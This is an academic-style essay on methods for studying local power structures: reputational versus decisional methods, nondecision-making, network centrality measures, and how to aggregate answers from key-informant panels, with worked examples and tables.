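The percentages leave out issues on which a group was split or the result was close to a tie. The direct effects come from a regression that estimates how outcomes vary with each group's preferences, holding the other groups' preferences constant. Only the representatives' effect was statistically significant.

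A researcher who counted only wins would have overestimated the notables' power. They were on the winning side nearly three-quarters of the time, but largely because they wanted what other people wanted. Schumaker found no case in which they prevailed against the main preference of the formal decision-makers. They also lost on some issues of obvious interest to business, including a rail-served industrial park and several downtown malls.

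Counting participation would have been misleading in a different way. The East Lawrence Improvement Association, a neighbourhood group, took part in eight issues, more than any other organisation except the Chamber of Commerce and the local newspaper, but won on only a quarter of them. The Chamber took part in 16 and won on two-thirds. The association would therefore rank near the top for activity but much lower for success. Both rankings would come from the same decisions, so the choice of measure within the decisional method matters, as well as the choice between decisional and reputational methods.

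The Lawrence figures do not rule out that the notables had influence of their own. The regression had only 28 issues and six sets of preferences that tended to be correlated with one another, so its estimates are imprecise. The notables' effect of 0.31 was not significantly different from zero, but any symmetrical confidence interval around 0.31 that includes zero also includes 0.62, the estimate for the representatives. And if a banker persuaded a city commissioner, the regression would count the banker's influence as the commissioner's.

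A proposed city programme called Lifeline failed after notables organised a charitable alternative, Warm Hearts, which helped convince wavering commissioners that the city's version was unnecessary. Because the notables had not actively opposed the ordinance, a decisional study that recorded only who spoke for and against it would have missed their influence.

### What lies behind a reputation

Critics of the reputational method had a simpler explanation for low agreement. In a summary that Rice quotes, Michael Aiken and Paul Mott listed the objections that the method "measures opinions about power, not power itself", confuses status with power, and overlooks specialisation by issue. Because every panel may share the same mistaken belief, a reputational list's stability alone does not show that it captures a separate kind of power.

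Critics often cited Seattle, where Delbert Miller had used the reputational method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Wolfinger (1971) points out in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that Miller regarded a proposed right-to-work law as the most important issue of the period. Most of the top influentials favoured the law but were afraid to support it in public, and it was defeated. The defeat counts against the claim that these men ran Seattle. It counts less strongly against a narrower claim about city affairs, because right-to-work laws are made at state level, where a city's businessmen also have to contend with voters from the rest of the state.

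*Unpacking reputational power* (Fischer and Sciarini, 2015) looked more systematically at why informants call some actors powerful, using ten political decision-making processes in Switzerland. The results were reassuring about the method on the whole, but informants systematically attributed more power to actors they collaborated with. Fischer and Sciarini suspected that informants either misperceived their partners' power or exaggerated it to make their own organisations look more important.

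Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2021), in *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics*, applied Hunter's approach to national climate policy in six European Union countries. They gave organisations a list of everyone involved and asked which were especially influential. In every country, the organisations that replied, 401 in total, were more likely to name their own collaborators. Holding the other factors in the model constant, collaboration multiplied the odds of a nomination by about 2 in Czechia and nearly 6 in Sweden. Government departments also received extra nominations in all six countries.

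Organisations' efforts to gain influence mattered less consistently. In three of the six countries, organisations that lobbied often were more likely to be named. Those that often did media work received more nominations in three countries and fewer in two.

Simple favouritism does not explain these results well. Organisations were no more likely to name others that shared their policy beliefs in any of the six countries, and in Finland and Germany they were more likely to name those that disagreed with them. The effect of collaboration is harder to interpret. Organisations may overrate partners whose work they see, but they may also seek out partners who really are influential, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

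These were organisations in national politics, so the size of the effects may not carry over to individuals in a town, but the direction of the bias still matters for choosing a panel. In Germany and Ireland, for example, businesses were especially likely to name other businesses. If a city panel is mostly business people, adding more of them will make the list more stable but won't remove an error they share.

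### Issues that never come up

High agreement between methods can also be misleading. If all three classic methods produced the same forty names in a city, those forty might still not hold most of the power, because every method could have missed the same thing.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power also works by confining public decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making. Prevailing values, political procedures and the expected reactions of powerful people can all keep a grievance from reaching a vote. Neither a decisional nor a positional list can show when this happens. Informants might know, but Bachrach and Baratz doubted that direct questions would help much, because the people involved may be unaware of what is happening or want to hide it.

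A shared omission of this kind also invalidates the correction for unreliability, which assumes that the errors in two measures are unrelated. If both methods miss the same people, their agreement will overstate how well either one measures power. Even the Lawrence study has this problem, because all 29 of its issues had reached the agenda of a governing body.

Wolfinger, who had observed Mayor Lee and his chief lieutenants in New Haven, replied that the idea of nondecisions was close to useless for research. He thought it rested on unrealistic assumptions and required data that were difficult or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers could get would not show who had power. He also objected that its proponents had stretched the term until it covered almost everything. Their later book on Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities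 on city task forces as nondecisions. He thought researchers could study the useful parts, such as the effects of different forms of government, without the concept.

Wolfinger was right about the definition, since a concept that covers every victory can't explain any of them. His point about missing data is weaker as a defence of the existing methods, because if suppressed issues can't be observed, researchers can't report that a city has none.

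The dispute over New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, a body of leading citizens attached to the renewal programme, shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. The commission did not object to Mayor Lee's proposals. Dahl took this as one of many signs that business did not control renewal, but his critics thought that Lee might have proposed only what business would accept. Wolfinger pointed to the scale of the programme. By 1966, on a measure based on federal grants, it came to about $790 per resident, against an average of about $54 for all cities. This suggests that Lee was not timid, but a large programme may have been just what business wanted, so the figure does not rule out the critics' account.

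Researchers can sometimes observe anticipated reactions. In the village that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman described in *Small Town in Mass Society*, the board tended to give way once supporters of a measure had organised enough backing, because it feared a rival slate of candidates at the next election. An observer who attended the meetings and knew the board members could see this, but a researcher who later read only the minutes would have seen an uncontroversial vote.

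Other signs only appear when researchers compare cities. Wolfinger mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that such comparisons might reveal issues that are missing from one city. If ten similar cities have argued about factory smoke and an eleventh has not, researchers would need to explain why. They would also have to measure the smoke, because the eleventh city may simply have cleaner air.

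## Mapping ties among leaders and organisations

A list of leaders doesn't show how they deal with each other. Newtown's bank president linked two informal committees, but on the reputational list he was one name among six. If two cities each had forty leaders, their lists would look much alike even if one city's leaders met every week and most of the other's had never spoken to each other. The leaders who met would find it far easier to agree on a plan and carry it out.

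A network study records a set of actors, who may be people or organisations, and the ties between pairs of them. Researchers use it to find out whether a city's leaders form one group or several, who connects the groups, and whether well-connected people get their way more often than others.

### Choosing the actors and the ties

The researcher first has to set the network's boundary by deciding which actors belong in it. Most studies start from a list of leaders, so anyone missing from the list is also missing from the network. Omissions do more damage in the network because the missing person's ties are lost too. If two groups of leaders communicate only through a party chairman who was left off the list, they will appear unconnected. Pappi (2015), in *Themenschwerpunkte einer Wissenschaftlerlaufbahn*, an account of his career, recalls that he and the American sociologist Edward Laumann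 wanted networks with the clearest possible boundaries. Without clear boundaries, the number of steps between two leaders would have meant little.

Researchers must next choose which ties to record. Two leaders may do business together, see each other socially, discuss public affairs or sit on the same board. Organisations may exchange money or information. Different ties can give quite different pictures of the same city. Baldassarri and Diani (2007) studied civic associations in Glasgow and Bristol and distinguished "social bonds", which are strong ties based on identity, from more instrumental "transactions". The associations formed dense clusters of bonds, and a smaller number of transactions linked the clusters. Researchers who recorded only the bonds could easily have concluded that the clusters were largely unconnected.

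Researchers collect ties from interviews or from records. In an interview, they might show each leader the full list and ask which people on it the leader regularly discusses city affairs with. They then need a rule for when A names B but B does not name A. Counting a tie if either person reports it captures more ties, while counting it only if both do guards against people who exaggerate their connections. Pappi's later studies of national policy counted only flows of information that both sender and receiver confirmed.

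Membership records avoid the problem of conflicting answers. Two people have a tie if they sit on the same board, so a board with m members creates m(m − 1)/2 ties. A charity with a 20-member board adds 190 ties, while five companies with four directors each add only 30 in total. The charity's board will dominate the network even if it is the least important body in the data and meets only once a year to approve the accounts. One remedy is to give each tie a weight of 1/(m − 1), so that each member's ties from any one board add up to 1, whatever the board's size.

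### Degree, betweenness and centralisation

The standard definitions of centrality come from *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978) by Linton Freeman, who had also compared leader lists in Syracuse. Earlier researchers had agreed that the middle of a star-shaped network is the most central position possible, but for different reasons. Freeman turned those reasons into separate measures.

An actor's degree is the number of other actors directly tied to it. Dividing degree by n − 1, where n is the number of actors in the network, makes it comparable between networks of different sizes. Freeman took degree as an index of potential communication activity.

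Betweenness is how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. For an actor k,

betweenness = sum, over all pairs of other actors, of (shortest paths through k ÷ all shortest paths between the pair)

If a mayor is the only link between a banker and a union leader, that pair adds one point to the mayor's betweenness. If a newspaper editor also knows both of them, the mayor and the editor each get half a point. Freeman saw betweenness as a potential for control, because a go-between can withhold or distort what passes between the others.

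His third measure, closeness, is the inverse of an actor's average distance from all the others. An actor close to the others needs few go-betweens and so is relatively independent. But the measure is unusable when the network splits into unconnected parts, as a divided city's might.

These measures describe individual actors. Network centralisation describes the whole network by how far its most central actor stands above the rest:

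degree centralisation = sum of (highest degree − each actor's degree) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

The denominator is the largest sum that n actors can produce, which happens only in a star. In a star of five leaders, the central leader has a degree of 4 and the others have a degree of 1. The differences are 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 12. The denominator is also 4 × 3 = 12, so centralisation is 1. In a ring, where each leader deals with two neighbours, every degree is 2, so the differences and centralisation are all 0.

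Betweenness centralisation applies the same idea to betweenness. The leader in the middle of the star lies between all six pairs of the other leaders, and none of the others lies between any pair. In the ring, each leader lies between one pair, so again nobody stands out.

Freeman calculated the measures for all 34 possible networks of five actors. These are six of them:

| Ties among five leaders | Degree centralisation | Betweenness centralisation |
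|---|---|---|
| Star: four leaders deal only with the fifth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two groups of three with one member in common | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chain | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Four leaders who all deal with each other, and an outsider who deals with nobody | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone deals with everyone | 0 | 0 |

The measures agree for star and ring networks but can differ considerably for networks between these two extremes. In a chain, no leader has many contacts, but the one in the middle can interrupt communication between the two halves.

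Four leaders who run a city together and shut out a fifth would be a small ruling group of the kind that elitists expected to find. Yet the network of four with an outsider scores only 0.25 on one measure and zero on the other, because Freeman's index reflects how far a single actor dominates. A low score therefore does not rule out centralised power, which a close-knit group can hold jointly.

Researchers need other measures to detect such a group. Density, the share of possible ties that exist, is 50 per cent in the ring and 100 per cent in the network where everyone deals with everyone. Researchers can also look for a core, such as the largest set of actors in which each has ties to at least three others in the set. Here, this would identify the four leaders and exclude the outsider.

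### Leaders with posts in several organisations

In 1970, Robert Perrucci and Marc Pilisuk looked for community power in the connections between organisations, focusing on people who held high posts in several at once. Someone who runs a bank, chairs the hospital board and sits on the executive of the Chamber of Commerce can combine money, staff and contacts that no single post provides.

In *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, Lewis repeated a study of a small midwestern community after twelve years. The earlier study was probably Perrucci and Pilisuk's. The number of organisations and leaders had more than doubled, but Lewis still found a small group of leaders who linked organisations. These leaders represented private business much more often than before. The group contained a smaller one whose members were extremely close through business, social life and shared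 values. Most of the structure had survived, although different people now held the positions in it.

A small group of people who hold several posts each is weak evidence of concentrated power. If each of a town's 1,000 posts went to someone chosen at random from the same 1,000 people, about 19 people would hold four or more. The closeness that Lewis found is better evidence, because chance would not give these people similar values or make them friends. Some of that closeness could still result from the posts, since people who serve on the same boards get to know each other.

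Lewis also found that economic resources mattered for general influence in the community but not for reaching the higher levels of leadership. A researcher who used wealth to predict who would link organisations would therefore have missed part of what distinguished the top group.

Organisations can also link other organisations. Herman Turk and Mitsuyo Hanada, in INSNA's bulletin *Connections* (1979), studied associations that bring together a city's organisations around shared interests. They treated each association as the centre of a rudimentary star-shaped network. They expected these associations to be most common in cities with a moderate number of organisations, because a city with few has little to coordinate and one with very many is hard to coordinate. They also expected them to be less common in cities with strong links to the outside world. Across 104 of the largest American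 cities, the results went in the predicted directions, but their improved equation explained only 15 per cent of the variation. An association's existence also does not show that its members deal with each other through it.

### Altneustadt and the studies that followed

The best-known network study of a local elite is Laumann and Pappi's *Networks of Collective Action* (1976), about a West German town they called Altneustadt ("old new town"). Pappi had funding for a community study when Laumann came to Cologne on sabbatical, and the two added the elite study to test whether network analysis could describe a town's power structure and explain the outcomes of its collective decisions.

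The researchers built separate networks for different ties, including discussion of municipal affairs and private contact. They measured the distance between two leaders as the number of steps in the shortest chain connecting them, then used a statistical technique, smallest space analysis, to turn the distances into a map. Leaders who talk directly appear close together, and those who can reach each other only through several others appear far apart. Leaders near the middle can generally reach everyone else in a few steps.

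A map like this is evidence about power only when researchers compare it with something else, such as reputation. Pappi's correlation of 0.43 between reputation and centrality probably comes from the same town.

*Networks of Collective Action* also maps how the elite divided over selected local issues. If supporters and opponents of a new road occupy separate regions of the discussion map, the network probably reflects a lasting political division. If they are mixed together, leaders who disagree about the road must still be talking to each other, and the map will be of little help in predicting the next dispute. Even a clear division does not show which side will win, because the larger or better-connected side may have no control over the decision.

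Pappi returned to the town with Peter Kappelhoff and Christian Melbeck to address this. They recorded the leaders' organisations and posts more precisely, and used a model in which leaders exchange resources that give them influence. The approach goes back to the sociologist James Coleman. In its basic form, each actor has some control over each issue and some interest in it, and trades control over issues that matter little to him or her for control over those that matter more. Power then depends on what the others want:

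value of an issue = sum of (each actor's power × that actor's interest in the issue)

power of an actor = sum of (the actor's control over each issue × the value of that issue)

Suppose that a banker has full control over credit and a mayor has full control over zoning. The banker's interest is 80 per cent in zoning and 20 per cent in credit. The mayor's is 60 per cent in zoning and 40 per cent in credit. Because each controls one issue completely, each one's power equals the value of that issue. If B is the banker's power and M the mayor's, then

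B = 0.2B + 0.4M

and so M = 2B. The mayor has two-thirds of the power and the banker one-third. Counting resources would have made them equal, since each controls one thing, but the banker needs zoning more than the mayor needs credit.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates of interest and control, which usually come from interviews and the researcher's judgment. The basic model also assumes that everyone can trade with everyone else. A network map can show where that assumption is doubtful, because two people with no contact and no go-between are unlikely to strike a bargain.

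Other researchers used the Altneustadt data to develop a different idea of position. Two leaders are structurally equivalent if they have the same ties to everyone else, whether or not they are tied to each other. The heads of two rival hospitals, for example, may never speak but deal with the same banks, officials and donors. Burt (1977), in *Positions in Multiple Network Systems, Part Two*, grouped the town's elite by their patterns of relations and examined how prestige was related to possessing resources. This approach can show that two people in opposing camps have similar opportunities, which a search for close-knit groups would miss.

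Laumann, Peter Marsden and Joseph Galaskiewicz extended the Altneustadt approach to two American towns in 1977. Comparing towns this way requires the same boundary rule and questionnaire in both, and even that may not be enough. If each leader may name three contacts, a network of 50 leaders can contain at most 150 of 2,450 possible nominations, or 6 per cent. A network of 25 leaders can contain 75 of 600, or 12.5 per cent. The town with the shorter leader list would look about twice as close-knit only because of the limit on names.

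### Money, information and support

In work published in 1979, Galaskiewicz also studied exchanges between organisations, shifting the focus from which people know each other to which organisations depend on each other. A later study, *Positions, Roles, and Dependencies in a Community Interorganization System* (1984), covers flows of money, information and moral support in two communities and compares organisations' positions in these networks with their perceived influence in community affairs.

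In the money network, the study distinguishes organisations that generate resources, consume them or pass them on. The number of ties an organisation has, its degree, does not show these differences. A shelter that receives grants from twelve donors and a foundation that makes grants to twelve charities both have a degree of 12, but the foundation can usually survive losing one charity more easily than the shelter can survive losing a major donor. A community fund that collects from companies and distributes to charities has a different kind of influence, because it can decide which charities receive the companies' money, though it may have little of its own.

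In *The Organizational State* (1987), Laumann and David Knoke applied the organisational approach to national energy and health policy in the United States. According to Hoffmann-Lange, they listed participating organisations from congressional testimony, newspapers and lobbyist registers, then asked experts for more names and added any organisation with at least five nominations. About three-quarters of the organisations were private, but government bodies occupied the core of both networks, with major interest groups around them and organisations with smaller claims at the edge.

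These results show why counting names can mislead. Private organisations were a large majority of the participants but did not hold the central positions. Hoffmann-Lange makes a similar point about positional studies that combine several sectors. If a researcher interviews 300 business leaders and 50 politicians and weights them equally, the combined results will mostly describe business. She argues that valid conclusions about a whole elite require weighting individuals by their influence, and that only an analysis of decision-making networks can provide those weights.

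Knoke, Pappi and colleagues later applied the approach to labour policy in the United States, Germany and Japan. Pappi thought policy depends on how much access affected groups have to the people who make binding decisions. An interest group with a hundred ties to other interest groups may therefore have less influence than one with a few reliable contacts in the ministry or legislature.

### Missing answers

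Network studies suffer more from non-response than ordinary surveys do, because each tie involves two people. The 1995 survey of the German national elite gives an idea of how many leaders will answer: Hoffmann-Lange reports 2,341 interviews with 3,941 office-holders, a response rate of 59.4 per cent. If a network study had the same rate, and if responding had nothing to do with a person's ties, then

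chance that at least one of two people responds = 1 − 0.406² = 84 per cent

chance that both respond = 0.594² = 35 per cent

A study that counts a tie if either person reports it could record up to 84 per cent of the ties, but one that requires both to report it could record only about a third.

Missing answers can also make a city look more or less centralised than it is. In the star of five leaders, suppose the one in the middle refuses to be interviewed. If one person's report is enough to count a tie, the other four leaders' answers keep the star intact. If both people must confirm a tie, every tie disappears and centralisation falls from 1 to 0. In the ring, losing one leader's answers under the stricter rule leaves a chain of four, and centralisation rises from 0 to 0.33. The busiest people are often the hardest to interview, so it makes sense to calculate the results under both rules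 and report how far they differ.

### Ties without influence, and centrality without power

Even a complete map may show mostly who talks to whom. Freeman was careful to write of *potential* activity and *potential* control. Betweenness assumes that messages take the shortest route, and that people choose at random when several routes are equally short. But a developer who distrusts the mayor's assistant can telephone the mayor directly, and the assistant's high betweenness then gives the assistant very little control. In *Social Network Analysis*, Mizruchi describes the place of human agency as one of the main controversies over the network approach. In a city, two people can hold the same position in the network while only one of them makes use of it.

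Researchers can check an apparent tie by following particular decisions. If a banker appears to connect business with city hall, there should be occasions when the banker carried a proposal, arranged a meeting or delayed something. Asking who gave help or advice on a named issue also gives better evidence than asking who talks to whom in general.

The definition of a tie also matters. If a researcher defines a tie as one leader naming another as influential, a person's number of incoming ties is the same as their reputational score, so the two measures are guaranteed to agree. A fair comparison needs ties from a separate question or, better, a separate source.

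Some leaders and organisations are central in a network partly because of their formal role. A city manager talks to department heads, councillors, contractors and neighbourhood groups because the post requires it. The government bodies at the core of Laumann and Knoke's networks may have been there partly because anyone who wants a law changed has to contact them. Their centrality is still meaningful, since legal authority is a source of power. But if a network measure only reproduces the list of offices, it adds little to the positional method.

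To test whether betweenness adds anything, a researcher can compare people in similar posts, such as ten council members with equal votes, and check whether those with higher betweenness get more of their proposals adopted. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here because one person's ties are also other people's ties. A simple alternative is to keep the network fixed, shuffle the success scores among the ten members several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled scores produce a relationship as strong as the real one. The researcher should also measure the ties before the votes, because people may seek out a council member who has started to win.

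Researchers can use records to map far more people than they could interview. Larsen has used network analysis to identify a power elite for Denmark as a whole and to examine how the largest corporations connect with other sectors. For a city, board lists and committee rolls could supply similar data without the problem of people refusing to take part. But such records would not have shown that Newtown's bank president linked his two committees, because both were informal.

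## Choosing key informants and combining their answers

Local people often know things that board lists don't record. A key informant is a person whom researchers question about a city because his or her position provides knowledge of it. For example, a newspaper editor who has watched ten years of zoning disputes can tell a researcher in an hour who usually wins them. By asking a panel of such people, researchers can use observations that a decisional study would have to reconstruct from minutes and long interviews.

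Panels suit studies that need a little information about each of many cities. Humphrey and Krannich (1980), in *The Promotion of Growth in Small Urban Places*, examined whether towns that promoted growth actually grew. They took a stratified random sample of 100 Pennsylvania municipalities with 7,000 to 50,000 residents. They combined census and other statistics with mailed questionnaires from 336 key informants, an average of 3.4 per municipality. Schumaker interviewed 239 people in Lawrence alone, and at that rate 100 places would have required 23,900 interviews.

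The table compares how much work each design takes. The interview counts come from the studies. The working time is a rough estimate that allows one day to arrange, hold and write up each interview, and a quarter of a day to follow up and code each mailed questionnaire.

| Design and example | Interviews or questionnaires per city | Working time (estimate) | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional study of 29 issues, Lawrence | 239 interviews, plus five surveys of residents | 48 weeks, without the surveys | 1 to 3 years (estimate); New Haven took several years |
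| Study of one neighbourhood issue, East Side | 90 interviews | 18 weeks | 4 to 6 months (estimate) |
| Reputational study, two Ohio towns | At most 27 and 34 interviews | 5 to 7 weeks | 2 to 3 months (estimate) |
| Mailed informant panel, 100 Pennsylvania places | 3.4 questionnaires on average | About 1 day | 2 to 3 months for all 100 together (estimate) |

The Ohio estimate is probably a little low, because two people interviewed the judges together. Guseman and Hall thought that most projects need only one of the three classic methods, and would choose it based on the project's scale, the time and money available, and how much the planners want to involve local leaders.

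A panel is inexpensive partly because it provides less information. With four questionnaires, a researcher can learn whether the Chamber of Commerce usually gets its way, but can't compile a full list of leaders or explain how the Chamber does it. If the researcher forgot to ask about the hospital, there are no interview notes to check.

### Which posts to sample and what to ask

Given and Mitchell wanted their Ohio judges to know about different fields, such as politics, education, religion, farming and business, and relied on the county agricultural agents for names. This gave them a varied panel, but it let one person choose the candidates, and most people recommend those they already know. The National Opinion Research Center instead interviewed the holders of the same posts in each of its fifty-one cities. With this method, some informants will be new to the job or uninterested in local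 affairs. Still, fixed posts are better for comparing cities, because otherwise two cities may appear to differ only because the panel consisted of bankers in one and union officials in the other.

*An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* gives a reason not to ask only the most senior people. In its two case studies, top managers and the entire workforce had assessed their organisation's "dynamic capabilities", roughly its ability to adapt. Groups of informants, with and without management responsibility, gave more accurate assessments than single top managers did. A city panel could likewise include a deputy planning director or a reporter as well as the mayor.

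Researchers also have to decide whether to ask about facts or judgements. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, compared key informants' answers with a household survey in two rural areas, Rukuzye and Magwero. The informants were most reliable on facts such as whether a place had a school, which officials worked there and when farmers planted their crops. They agreed much less on judgements, such as how people regarded farmers who had fish ponds.

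But a factual question can also go badly. These are the averages of the informants' estimates, with the survey results beside them:

| | Rukuzye: informants | Rukuzye: survey | Magwero: informants | Magwero: survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult literacy | 66% | 66% | 56% | 77% |
| Households headed by women | 31% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Day and seasonal labourers | 41% | 8% | 45% | 21% |
| Households keeping chickens | 89% | 75% | 97% | 70% |
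| Households keeping goats | 38% | 28% | 38% | 21% |
| Households keeping cattle | 30% | 14% | 33% | 10% |

The informants in Rukuzye put the share of adults who work as labourers at five times the survey figure, even though this is a question of fact. An informant's accuracy seems to depend on whether they could have seen the answer, which is possible for the presence of a school but not for a percentage.

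An informant can answer "Did the Chamber of Commerce publicly oppose the school bond?" by recalling one event. Answering "How much influence does the Chamber have?" requires the informant to recall many events, weigh them and compare the result with some idea of what is normal. A researcher can often replace the second kind of question with several of the first kind, asking who proposed a measure, who opposed it and who won. The researcher then weighs the answers by the same rule in every city. This makes the questionnaire longer and still misses influence that the informants never saw.

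### How many informants

Suppose each informant rates how centralised power is in their city. If 30 per cent of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between cities and the other 70 per cent is individual error, one informant's rating has a reliability of 0.3. This is also the expected correlation between the ratings of two informants from the same city.

If k informants make unrelated errors, averaging their ratings leaves the real differences intact and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

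reliability of k informants = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/k)

For any single-informant reliability r, the same reasoning gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k informants = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3, four informants give a reliability of 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63, and eleven give 3.3/4, or about 0.83. Going from one informant to four adds about 0.33, while going from eleven to twenty adds only about 0.07.

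A few reliable informants can replace a larger number of less reliable ones. Averaging the answers of three people with a reliability of 0.6 each gives a reliability of 0.82, about the same as averaging the answers of eleven people at 0.3. In *Extracting Wisdom from Experts and Small Crowds*, Maestas, Buttice and Stone examined this trade-off between a larger local pool and a more expert one, using three surveys that asked parallel questions about political candidates. Experts can be expensive to reach and slow to reply, so a larger panel is sometimes a cheaper way to get the same reliability.

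The formula's predictions may not hold for real panels. Krannich and Humphrey (1986), in *Using Key Informant Data in Comparative Community Research*, checked informants' answers from a study, probably the Pennsylvania one, of how small urban places organise themselves to attract growth. They found mixed evidence that several informants per place can provide reliable and valid data.

In the Pennsylvania results, ten attributes of the municipalities together explained 24 per cent of the differences in population growth, but efforts to attract industry and commerce had no significant effect. If the measure of those efforts came from the informants, and each informant's answers had a reliability of 0.3, the combined answers of an average of 3.4 informants would have a reliability of about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.25 with growth would then appear as about 0.19, just under the 0.20 that a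 simple correlation needs to reach significance in a sample of 100. The efforts may have made no difference, but a study with so few informants could easily have missed a modest effect.

### When informants make the same mistake

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that informants' errors are unrelated, but in Magwero they were related. On average, informants there thought that 97 per cent of households kept chickens, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, while the survey figure was 70 per cent.

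The informants were better educated, better off and more powerful than most people in the area, and many came from outside it. They overestimated the number of households with chickens, goats and cattle in both places, perhaps because they pictured households like their own. The FAO also warned that elders and village headmen like to present their villages as harmonious. A mayor may do the same when a researcher asks about conflict in the city.

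To see the effect on reliability, suppose again that two informants' ratings of the same city correlate at 0.3. This time, only 0.2 of the variance comes from real differences between cities, and 0.1 comes from errors that all the informants in a city share. A researcher sees the correlation of 0.3 and calculates that eleven informants have a reliability of 0.83. But the share of the variation that reflects real differences is

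0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7/11) = 0.55

However many informants the researcher adds, this share can never exceed two-thirds. Nothing in the informants' own answers reveals the problem.

The informants' bias clearly differed between the FAO's two areas, so comparing the areas would not have cancelled it out. The informants' averages put the two areas in the opposite order from the survey on literacy, chickens and cattle, and showed no difference on goats. They matched the survey's order only on labourers and households headed by women. Two areas are too few to generalise from, and some of the survey's own differences are small.

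The best protection against shared errors is to choose informants who are likely to make different mistakes. Four people from business, labour, city hall and a neighbourhood group may agree less than four bankers do and still produce a more accurate average. The researcher can also check whether the whole panel errs in the same direction by asking a few questions whose answers are on record, such as the result of a past referendum.

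### Merging yes and no answers

Averages work for ratings, but many questions are about whether something happened. If one informant reports that a citizens' group fought a rezoning and three do not, the researcher has to decide what to record for the city.

Schwartz, Bridger and Hyman (2001) tested four rules for combining informants' answers in *A Validity Assessment of Aggregation Methods for Multiple Key Informant Survey Data*: "any yes", "partial yes", "modal yes" and "modal no". Under "any yes", one informant's report is enough to count an event. "Partial yes" presumably gives some credit to an event that only part of the panel reports. The two modal rules follow the most common answer and presumably differ in how they settle a tie. "Any yes" and "partial yes" classified more cases correctly than either modal rule.

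It may seem odd that a majority did worse than a single voice, but informants usually fail by not knowing about something. Suppose, with invented figures, that an informant reports 40 per cent of the events that really happened and 5 per cent of those that did not. With four informants per city, the results are:

| Rule | Real events detected | Non-events accepted | Correct if half the events happened | Correct if one in ten happened |
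|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 87% | 19% | 84% | 82% |
| At least two (a tie counts as yes) | 52% | 1% | 76% | 94% |
| At least three (a tie counts as no) | 18% | Under 0.1% | 59% | 92% |

So the "any yes" rule works best when events are common and worst when they are rare. This makes Schwartz and colleagues' result a good guide for ordinary local activity, which most informants only partly see, but a risky one for unusual activity such as bribery.

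Under the "any yes" rule, larger panels accept more events that never happened. With eleven informants, the rule would accept 43 per cent of them. If eleven people reply in one city and four in another, the first will seem to have had more events even if the two cities are identical. A researcher who uses this rule should use the same number of replies from each city, or at least check whether scores rise with the number of replies.

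### Estimating who knows the answers

All these rules give a well-informed editor and a newcomer the same vote. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) gave anthropologists a way to weight informants by their knowledge even when the researcher does not know the right answers. The method assumes that people who know an answer will give the same one, while people who guess will often differ, so the informants who agree most with everyone else probably know the most.

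The consensus model has three assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for every informant. Informants answer independently, so they match only through knowledge or lucky guesses. And each informant has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question on the list. Someone who doesn't know picks at random from the L possible answers, so

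chance of a correct answer = D + (1 − D)/L

For two informants with competences D₁ and D₂,

chance that their answers match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

With yes-or-no questions L is 2, and the second formula rearranges to

D₁D₂ = 2 × (share of answers that match) − 1

Suppose that informants A and B match on 78 per cent of the questions, A and C on 70 per cent, and B and C on 67.5 per cent. The products of their competences are then 0.56 for A and B, 0.40 for A and C, and 0.35 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence: 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64. A's competence is therefore 0.8, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.5. With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, and the researcher looks for the values that fit them best.

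The competences then serve as weights. In an example from *Culture as Consensus*, one informant has a competence of 0.8 and another 0.2, so they answer correctly 90 and 60 per cent of the time. If the first says yes and the second says no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that yes is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

On the same figures, the first informant would narrowly outweigh five people like the second.

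Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the key, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. When they kept only four students, two good and two poor, the method still got 37 right. A majority vote among these four would have tied on ten questions. The method's weights resolved seven of the ties correctly, and the other three were its only errors.

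They also calculated how many informants a study needs. If the average competence is 0.7, nine informants are enough to classify at least 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly with 99 per cent confidence. If it is 0.5, the study needs 23. These figures are minimums and apply only if the assumptions hold.

When the method combined the answers of all 41 students, it got only one question wrong. It concluded that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, because most of the students thought so. The method measures agreement with the group, which is the same as knowledge only if the group is right. If most of a city's informants wrongly believe that a retired banker still runs the city, an informant who knows better will get a low competence score.

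The assumption of one shared truth can also fail. In a Guatemalan town, informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and then by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. Romney and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds how many patterns lie behind a set of correlations. If everyone draws on the same truth, there should be one dominant pattern, with every informant positively related to it. For contagion, the largest pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the next for 8 per cent. For hot and cold remedies, the two largest accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 informants were negatively related to the largest. The model did not apply to remedies because the informants had no common set of beliefs about them.

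In a divided city, business and union leaders may each have a consistent account of who matters, and averaging the two would produce an account that neither group recognises. The factor test may reveal the split, but only if the researcher asks enough questions to compare the informants' answers. A researcher could get forty questions by asking whether each of eight organisations took an active part in each of five recent decisions. Informants are more likely to share an answer to these questions than to "Who really runs this city?"

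### Expert panels and language models

The largest modern data sets of this kind cover countries instead of cities. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks experts questions such as whether a country's media are biased against the opposition. A typical score combines the answers of six experts, and a statistical model corrects for differences in how strictly they rate.

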